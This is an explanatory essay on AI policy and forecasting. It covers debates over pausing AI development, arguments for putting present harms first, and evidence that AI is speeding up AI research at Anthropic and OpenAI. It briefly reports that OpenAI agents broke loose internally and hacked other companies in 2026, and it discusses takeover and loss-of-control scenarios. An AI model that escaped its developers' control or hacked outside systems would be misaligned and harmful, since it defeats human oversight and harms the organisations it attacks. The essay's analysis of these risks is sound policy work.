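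How much surveillance a ban would need depends largely on how long it lasts. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computation required to train a model of a given ability falls to about a third of its previous level each year. If training a dangerous model took 100,000 chips today, training an equally capable one in five years would take only about 400 at that rate (100,000 ÷ 3⁵). Inspectors can watch a few enormous data centers, but finding every group of 400 chips would be far more intrusive. A ban would presumably slow the improvements in algorithms that reduce the computation needed, but it might not stop them. Hodak's objection is therefore strong against a permanent ban and much weaker against a pause of several months at a few companies.

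A trigger also has to leave enough time to act. A company can stop a training run almost immediately, but a treaty may take years to negotiate. If governments wait until AI does half of all AI research before starting talks, they will probably be too late. The best reply to the critics is to begin the slow measures now and hold back only the quick ones. By this reasoning, companies should already be securing their models against theft.

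Even then, people have to act when the evidence arrives. The blogger Scott Alexander had argued against companies pausing on their own, partly because conditional agreements should be easier to get. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a conditional pause requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence, which they rarely do. The same problem could undermine a trigger. If a company's AI wrote nine-tenths of its code while people still chose every experiment, its managers could argue that AI did much less than half of the research, and billions of dollars would depend on the answer. A trigger is unlikely to work unless the company agrees beforehand on how to measure it and lets an outsider do the measuring.

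Irving also describes a less disruptive pause, in which one company stops its research on more capable models, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if its rivals don't follow. Someone who rejects a long industry-wide halt could still accept this.

People who favor preparing now without emergency measures would support stronger action under some conditions. MacAskill and Moorhouse's trigger and the if-then commitments specify those conditions in advance. Erdil has not named a similar threshold, but his reasoning suggests that he should become more willing to pause if AI systems keep making large research gains without more chips or data.

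Erdil has moved his forecasts earlier. In 2023 he held a public discussion about timelines with Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, and he later described his own timeline as about ten times longer than Kokotajlo's. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, he said that some of his predictions from that discussion had been too conservative, especially about mathematics. A 2025 interview with him and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. His median for full automation is now 2040. A critic could reasonably say that if he keeps moving his dates earlier, he should move them further now instead of waiting for the next surprise.

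### What Erdil and Kokotajlo agree on

The two men agreed on more than Patel had expected. Although they give different odds, both think an intelligence explosion is likely enough that society needs a sensible plan. They also agree that the United States should stop antagonizing China if a global treaty will be necessary. Kokotajlo rejected Patel's description of him as someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. He instead claims that people will probably lose control to misaligned AI unless companies slow down substantially.

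Besides the odds, Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about whether to pause now and how well powerful AI systems would treat people. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that year to be able to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry about as fast as a person. If Erdil is right, waiting a year before deciding on a pause would do little harm and provide much better evidence. But if Kokotajlo is right, that evidence will come in the same year as superintelligence, and a pause may no longer be possible.

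## The case for putting present harms first

AI already does harm. Automated decisions reproduce old biases, and people use generative AI to make fake pornography of real women and videos of events that never happened. Some experts think governments and researchers should concentrate on problems like these and set aside the singularity until there is better evidence that it is coming.

People who put present harms first make three arguments. One is that money and attention are limited, while present harms are certain. Another is that AI spreads through society slowly enough for ordinary policy to keep up. The last is that predictions of inevitable AGI come more from interests and habits of thought than from technical knowledge. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others.

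### Limited money and attention

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025) argues that policymakers and researchers should give "the bulk of their time and energy" to more urgent AI risks. It approves of governments paying less attention to existential risk at the 2025 AI summit in Paris than at earlier summits. But it accepts that nobody has solved the alignment problem and that the danger must eventually be faced.

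Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made a fuller case in the magazine Noema in 2023, arguing that governments can pass only so many laws a year and academics can study only so many risks. An asteroid could wipe out humanity, yet countries spend little on deflecting one, because a strike is unlikely and other problems are more pressing. They also warn against a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any chance of it above zero outweighs every other problem.

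They are right about infinities, but the case for working to prevent extinction doesn't depend on infinite values. Suppose a program would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million. With about 8 billion people alive, it would save 8,000 lives on average (8,000,000,000 × 0.000001). A program that cost the same and saved 10,000 people from faulty medical software would be better, and one that saved 1,000 would be worse.

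The comparison therefore depends on how much the money would change, and this gives present harms an advantage. A hospital can measure whether new software saves lives and replace it if it doesn't, but nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the risk of extinction. However, attempts to fix a known harm can still fail. A government could spend a great deal on fighting disinformation and achieve very little.

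Brookings' order of priorities also depends on the danger being distant. Its commentary called general intelligence "remote" and found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to matching even a human technician at AI research. That claim is now outdated, since by November 2026 forecasters were arguing about how much AI had already sped up research at Anthropic.

Brookings also cited a survey in which 76 percent of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Their judgment applies only to scaling, and companies keep adding other methods.

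Richards and his co-authors rely less on dates. They argue that an AI system would need people until machines ran the mines, power stations, chip factories and shipping that keep it going. Each step toward such an economy would be a "checkpoint" at which people could notice the danger and give it a higher priority. Their argument is a sensible answer to fears of sudden extinction, but it is weaker against other kinds of takeover, since an AI that still needed people might control them instead of killing them. It also assumes the warning would come early enough for people to prepare.

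### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Some critics go further and say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In 2016 the researcher Kate Crawford called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today" (quoted in Baum 2016). A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* criticizes, told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today."

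Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as an existential risk. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

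Participants then rated various outcomes. In the February experiment they rated how capable AI was of causing each one, in May how likely each was within ten years and how much it would matter, and in June all three. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the main ratings. The last column uses Hoes and Gilardi's corrected results, because they tested many hypotheses and some would look significant by chance.

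| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| The same | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| The same | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| The same | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
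| How much immediate harm would matter | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| The same | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The fall of 0.42 in May is the best evidence for the distraction claim. But the larger experiment in June did not replicate it, and its estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Participants in June rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it, regardless of what they had read.

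These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public stop caring about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about budgets and legislation, because participants could rate every problem as serious, while a parliamentary committee with time for one AI bill has to choose. Officials may also respond differently from the public, and years of news coverage may have effects that five headlines do not. Researchers would need to follow grants, staff and laws over time to find out whether concern about existential risk takes resources from present harms, and to account for the possibility that alarm increases total spending on AI problems.

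*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* therefore goes too far in concluding from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true." Hoes herself was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

Even people who worry about extinction may have a practical reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure for AI governance. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found evidence that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health than when it is extinction.

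### How fast AI changes society

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI could transform the world as much as electricity did, but they argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that this will take decades. A new AI method has little effect until somebody builds a useful product with it, people adopt the product, and organizations change how they work. Better models speed up only part of this process.

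Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric power did little for productivity. Factory owners had tried to replace their steam engines with electric generators without changing anything else. The large gains came after they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor see early signs of the same delay with AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Safety concerns slow adoption further, and hospitals have good reason to be slow after failures like that of a sepsis prediction tool made by the company Epic. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics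 for sepsis, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who had spotted the illness themselves.

If AI spreads this slowly, regulators can treat it much like cars and aircraft, by setting standards, inspecting products and punishing companies that neglect safety. Narayanan and Kapoor favor "resilience," society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They oppose drastic measures aimed at superintelligence, which they think would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

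Narayanan restated the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk he gave in Seoul in July. He said it holds "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it. He thinks an AI system that built its own successor would not automatically be as creative as a person, transform the economy or become superintelligent. Even a brilliant drug designer would have to wait for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

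He also reported that AI agents had become far more accurate over about two years but only slightly more reliable. An agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time is much more useful if people know which 70 percent of tasks it can do than if any task might fail.

This argument is strong for jobs and economic growth, but dangers can spread faster than benefits. In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson praised the original essay but asked what would follow if it were wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They conceded that attackers don't have to wait for slow organizations to adopt AI, so their argument about misuse depends on whether defenders can keep up, as they eventually did with computer viruses.

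AI companies' use of their own systems is another gap. The original essay holds that risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it. But the OpenAI agents that hacked other companies in the summer of 2026 had broken loose inside OpenAI itself. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably call this internal use a kind of deployment, but there was no cautious hospital or safety regulator to slow it down. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) makes the related point that effects that start gradually may not stay gradual.

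The case for putting present harms first also depends on ordinary policy working. Slow adoption of AI gives governments time to act, but they can waste it. In their reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the US federal government is bad at routine lawmaking. It had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

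### Habits of thought and business interests

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Mark Fisher and John Severini of Georgetown University's government department study why people expect AGI to transform society. They conclude that the disagreement is mostly about history and how technology changes, and that knowing how AI works does not settle it. People who expect a transformation have to assume that machines can be truly intelligent, that long trends are a sound basis for prediction, and that new ideas will arrive faster than new obstacles.

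People made predictions like this long before computers. The historian Henry Adams started from the growth of coal production and concluded in 1909 that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Skeptics also extrapolate from curves. Theodore Modis, a longtime critic of Ray Kurzweil, expects growth to level off in an S shape. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and got a ceiling of about 72 percent of the population, though he offered this only as a rough illustration. About 92 percent of people in the United States now use the internet.

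Fisher and Severini's criticism works well against anyone who calls the singularity inevitable, and against Kurzweil's claim that a single law of progress runs through the history of the universe. It is weaker against the forecasts of November 2026, which mostly extended recent measurements of AI research by a year or two and don't require a theory of all human history. Those forecasts could still be wrong, and David Thorstad disputes the assumption that growth would keep accelerating. Fisher and Severini say they aren't trying to discredit people who expect a transformation, and they find untestable assumptions on both sides.

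Other critics suspect a financial motive. O'Sullivan (2025) argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, accuses some chief executives of wanting regulation because it would protect them from new competitors. Frightening claims about a product can also make it sound impressive to customers and investors.

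The accusation became common again in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to slow down and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly agreed. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, reply that the executives may be trying to fool people and that AI may also be dangerous. A person's motives are a reason to check their claims, but don't make those claims false.

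Many people alarmed about AI also have no obvious way to profit from alarm. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 over his fears about AI. He has called a 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity "not an unreasonable estimate," but added that nobody knows how to make a sensible one. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." Most respondents to Field's survey, largely academics, thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Researchers who specialize in these risks do have a professional interest in the subject, as do researchers who study bias.

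People who play down the danger can also have conflicts of interest. Andreessen invests in AI, and one of Richards's co-authors is a vice president at Google. Brookings discloses that Meta is a donor, though it says donors do not influence its findings.

A better test for self-interest is to ask whom a measure would hurt. An expensive licensing system would hurt a start-up more than it would hurt Anthropic, so suspicion is reasonable when Anthropic asks for one. Halting research at the leading companies would cost them a great deal. Amodei wants a slower pace but opposes a pause, which is consistent with either sincere concern or self-interest.

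### If superintelligence turned out to be near

If strong evidence emerged that superintelligence would arrive within two years, the limits on money and attention would mostly become an argument for working on superintelligence instead. Brookings recommended putting other problems first because it thought there was "plenty of time," and it said protective measures would become necessary as companies approached general intelligence. Present harms would still deserve some effort, partly because people would go on suffering from them and partly because an expert in discrimination law can't easily switch to alignment research.

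If AI advanced very quickly, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the economy would hold up best. They say it applies even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because factories, courts and clinical trials would still take time. Their argument about safety would be much more vulnerable. It assumes that people using AI as a tool will remain about as capable as any AI system acting alone, and they doubt that superintelligence, as usually described, is a coherent idea. A system that far outperformed people equipped with the best tools would prove them wrong on both points.

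Narayanan has another objection that would still hold, and it would make preparation more urgent. He thinks a world in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be a disaster for human dignity and democracy, even if the systems were perfectly aligned.

If there were direct evidence that superintelligence was two years away, Fisher and Severini's doubts about prediction would no longer matter much. But they also warn that companies and countries that believe AGI is inevitable will race to build it first, and may bring it about as a result. That warning would become more important.

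### Measures that serve both aims

Seth Baum argued in 2016 that people don't have to choose between addressing near-term and long-term dangers. He wanted AI researchers to judge their work by its benefit to society, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. He also wanted more research on preventing harmful side effects, since the basic problem is the same for AI systems with very different levels of ability. For example, a military drone might kill civilians while attacking terrorists, and a superintelligent system built to trade shares might physically attack people in pursuit of profit.

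In their reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor call for investment in protecting schools, hospitals and power grids from hacking, because AI could make attacks on them easier. Better defenses would protect patients from ordinary criminals now. They would also make an AI takeover harder, since a takeover would probably involve hacking.

Some of this work is already urgent. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that the US government and companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are calling for a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Banks and hospitals need secure encryption regardless of when, or whether, superintelligence arrives.

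Funders must still choose between present harms and future risks when no single measure addresses both. Testing hiring software for racial bias probably does little to make superintelligence safer, and people rejected by biased software get little help from research on controlling superhuman systems.

The two aims also conflict over open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. A company can't take a model back once it has released it, so people who fear that AI will escape human control or help terrorists make weapons have good reason to restrict such releases. But Richards and his co-authors point out that limits on open release could make AI less transparent and help a few companies monopolize it. Outside researchers would find it harder to look for bias, and small companies would depend more on large ones.

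Narayanan and Kapoor add that restrictions would gain little time, because publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. A few months would do little to justify giving up open access if superintelligence is decades away, but they could be a large part of the time left to prepare if it is a year away.

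## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

AI is very probably speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and perhaps at other leading companies. Many people who doubt that superintelligence is near accept this. They disagree with the forecasters who expect it soonest about whether the speed-up will compound. If AI doubles the pace of research and the pace then holds steady, ten years of work takes five. But if each gain also makes the next one come sooner, the same work could take much less time, and the pace could keep rising.

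### How a feedback loop could grow or fade

A simple model from economics shows what the disagreement is about. In this model, software improves faster when more research effort goes into it and more slowly as researchers use up the easy gains:

growth rate of software = constant × effort^λ ÷ software^β

Here "software" means how much AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes growth only about 50 percent faster. One possible reason is that researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly further gains get harder as software improves. If β is 0.3, the same effort produces about 19 percent slower growth once the software is twice as good.

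While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire, but if AI does it, better software also means more effort. Under the model's assumption that software twice as good supplies twice the effort, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

If the first doubling takes six months, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, each later doubling takes about 0.81 times as long as the one before. The second takes 4.9 months, the third 4.0 and the fourth 3.2, and an endless series of doublings would take about 32 months in total. Software can't improve without limit, but the first ten doublings, which make it about a thousand times better, would take 28 months.

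If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.6, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. The first takes six months, the second 7.4 and the third 9.1, and the first ten take about 15 years in total. There is no explosion, even though AI is still doing all the research. If λ and β are equal, every doubling takes six months.

This version leaves out the chips researchers need to test their ideas. If labor and chips matter equally, and the number of chips is fixed, effort rises only with the square root of labor. This halves the effect of λ from 0.6 to 0.3, which equals β, so the acceleration in the first example disappears. One reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. That helps only if small experiments are a good guide to what will work in the largest models.

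Experiments also take time. Suppose no doubling can take less than two months, because a new model has to finish training. In the first example, the seventh doubling would reach that limit, and each later one would take two months. Software would still become 64 times better every year. A bottleneck can prevent the runaway growth in the equation and still leave progress too fast for most institutions to keep up with.

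### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence from inside a company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

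Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These are tasks where someone can state clearly what the model should do and grade the result. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but didn't mention that the conclusion was limited to well-specified tasks.

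The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The estimates vary a good deal.

| Estimate | Pace compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
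| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 95 percent interval covers uncertainty about each model's score but not about the method, and METR found that most of the alternative methods fit the data about equally well. METR suggests two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

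METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, as a cause. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

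METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the part skeptics would most like to check.

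Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this protected confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR said readers had to rely on its judgment more than is ideal, and that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

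METR's conclusion deserves more weight than an ordinary outside estimate because METR's staff saw much more than outsiders can. But the 80 percent figure is a subjective guess based partly on hidden evidence, and the forecasts that follow depend on it more than on any other number.

Anthropic had been more cautious. According to Brinsa, its August report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. The confidential version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two, though Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

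The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress." Anthropic would meet it if progress were twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI were plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

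### Whether something else explains the change

AI progress had already sped up before AI agents could help much with research. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best scores on its index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering and depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success.

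The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that Anthropic may have had the same acceleration as OpenAI, but later. The 2024 acceleration came mainly from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the industry's best models should be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, but each company seems to have doubled its pace only once.

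This serious alternative fits both the lower figure for all developers and METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It explains October 2026 less completely, because METR looked at the cause separately and had evidence that nostalgebraist had not seen. But the public chart alone gives little reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

Another possibility is a single jump. Between March 2024 and October 2025, Anthropic had no model the size of Mythos, its later and larger line, so someone looking only at public models could see one large step when Mythos arrived and no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz notes that this explanation fails once the chart includes newer unreleased models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw the chart in several ways and found that a jump followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one also fit the points quite well. The jump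 would then account for some of the improvement that METR, by fitting a straight line, attributes to a faster pace.

Measured acceleration also depends on the choice of tasks. Epoch AI compared four measures of progress, and three sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. The exception was WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies had not concentrated their reinforcement learning on such conditions, which may explain the difference. If so, some of the acceleration reflects what companies chose to train for.

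### How much faster the researchers are working

Cotra explains that doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling the work that researchers do, because progress comes from more training compute as well as better methods. If each supplied half of past progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allows for other assumptions by using a range of two to three times as fast.

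Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, the pace of progress grows with the square root of labor, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Cotra guesses that researchers' work would by now need to be sped up about tenfold. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days to work for each day that passes outside.

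In informal polls using emoji reactions on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This is close to Cotra's tenfold estimate, but the match is weak support for either figure. METR treated the poll result as very loose evidence, and Cotra's estimate could easily be several times too high or too low.

People can be wrong about how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20 percent slower, although they believed the tools had made them faster. A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial's data were unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial probably missed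 some of the people AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not reliably measure the time of people who ran several agents at once.

Code output is another clue. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose, and others at METR disagree with him.

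Cotra's arithmetic also supports the idea of a bottleneck. Under the example's assumptions, going from twice to four times the old pace would require methods to improve seven times as fast as they once did, which would take about 49 times the labor. AI may be able to supply that labor, since a company can run many copies of a model, but each further increase in speed needs a much larger increase in labor unless experiments become cheaper or chips more plentiful.

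### What OpenAI's data add

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, its pretraining loss figures. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says he released the figures to encourage companies to use loss as a shared safety measure, even though they would help competitors see where OpenAI stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

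The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

This change does not mean that OpenAI's models are getting more capable seven times as fast. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, stressed when he published his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Tracking only loss would have missed most of the improvement from OpenAI's GPT-4o to its later reasoning model o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the two models had roughly the same loss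 but capability scores of 127 and 149.

In 2026 the opposite seems to have happened, with loss breaking its earlier trend while two broader measures of capability stayed on theirs. In a note on December 5, METR suggested that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs, which would hide some of the gains from better pretraining. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research.

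The change in loss may also have little to do with AI doing research. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, the code name for a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied ideas people had saved up, and then trained larger models with computing power it already had. gw does not claim to know that this is right, but thinks other explanations should have to be more convincing than this one.

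This account is plausible because the timing fits and none of its steps requires AI to have sped up research. If it is correct, the fast decline should end once OpenAI has caught up. OpenAI's data are therefore weaker evidence of a feedback loop than METR's work at Anthropic, where the evaluators could at least question the people doing the research.

### From METR's figure to a forecast for 2027

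The AI Futures Project was forecasting automation by other means before METR's assessment. It once relied on the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, but nobody knew how long those tasks would have to be before AI could replace human programmers. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to use how much AI speeds programmers up. They subtracted one from the speed-up and extended the trend in the result. For example, a speed-up of 1.5 counts as 0.5. After two doublings that becomes 2, which means programmers work three times as fast.

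In November, Lifland and colleagues started from METR's two main figures, a doubled pace and an 80 percent share for AI. They concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is about 2 to the power of 0.8. The same calculation gives about 1.2 if the overall pace has risen 1.3-fold, and 2.4 if it has tripled. METR would not have been surprised by either overall pace, so its estimate is consistent with both a modest speed-up from AI and a very large one.

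They then ran their forecasting model many times with different assumptions and kept the runs in which AI's contribution reached 1.7 by November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027. When they also required a contribution of 1.2 in May, the dates became later, because the increase from May to November was slower than the typical increase in the runs they had kept.

A simpler method extended the recent trend in "research taste," meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run, and gave a date of July or September 2027. The method is a useful check because it doesn't depend on a feedback loop speeding up progress further, but it assumes that gains on measurable tasks translate into better judgment about research. The researcher Tom Davidson's toy model gave superintelligence within about a year, but only if a software-only explosion happens, which is the point in dispute.

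The weakest step is using one measurement of speed to predict that speed will keep rising. In the growth model, a company could double its pace whether λ was larger or smaller than β. The two cases differ only later, when doublings get either shorter or longer. A second estimate for May helps, but two uncertain estimates are weak evidence of a trend. A speed-up this large so soon was also very unlikely under the group's model, so the runs the group kept were unusual. Those runs may describe the world correctly, or they may have matched one number for the wrong reasons.

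Other well-informed people were surprised too. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Such surprises are a good reason to move forecasts earlier, but they also show how little anyone had predicted about this part of AI progress.

Even if AI takes over AI research in 2027, superintelligence might not follow quickly. The writer Karthik Tadepalli, who had largely endorsed METR's findings, argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) that METR's work does not address the step from automated AI research to superintelligence. People who expect a long delay usually think AI will lack data on work outside AI research, especially work that is hard to grade. An AI that can run any machine learning experiment may still have no good way to learn how to manage a hospital. METR's data give people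 who held that view before November no reason to abandon it.

Tadepalli also suspects that computing power for experiments drove part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a separate use of chips. If companies gave researchers many more chips for experiments, progress could have sped up without much help from AI, and it would slow again when the chip supply stopped growing so fast.

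### Reasons the growth might not last

David Thorstad makes a more general objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues that an intelligence explosion requires growth to keep accelerating through many rounds of improvement, and that its supporters have given little evidence for such an unusual claim. Chalmers, for instance, assumed that more intelligent systems would be proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. Thorstad thinks there is reason to expect the opposite, because good ideas become harder to find, the slowest part of a process limits the whole, and hardware eventually runs into physical limits.

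One of his examples is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. By the 2010s, each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This is strong evidence that easy gains run out, but it doesn't show that they run out too fast for an explosion. Over those four decades or so, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers doubled just over four times. Because the pace stayed roughly steady, the growth model implies that β was only about a fifth of λ. If the number of researchers had doubled each time the number of transistors did, progress would have accelerated.

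Thorstad has a better argument against that last condition. Exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in what computers can do, for example in playing chess. The growth model assumes that software twice as good supplies twice as much research effort. If it supplies much less, AI could improve for decades without setting off an explosion, even with a favorable λ and β.

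METR's findings weaken his case but don't defeat it. When he wrote in 2024, there was little direct evidence that AI could speed up its own development. Now there is some, but it covers about a year at one company, and his objection is about whether such growth can last through many rounds.

Ege Erdil's test for a software-only explosion is ten years of progress in six months, or 20 times the normal pace. METR's estimate for Anthropic is about twice the normal pace. In the first worked example above, each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the last, so progress reaches 20 times its starting speed after about 14 doublings, when software is some 20,000 times better. Nobody knows whether software can improve that much without more chips, and the growth model can't be used to find out, because it has no limit on how good software can get.

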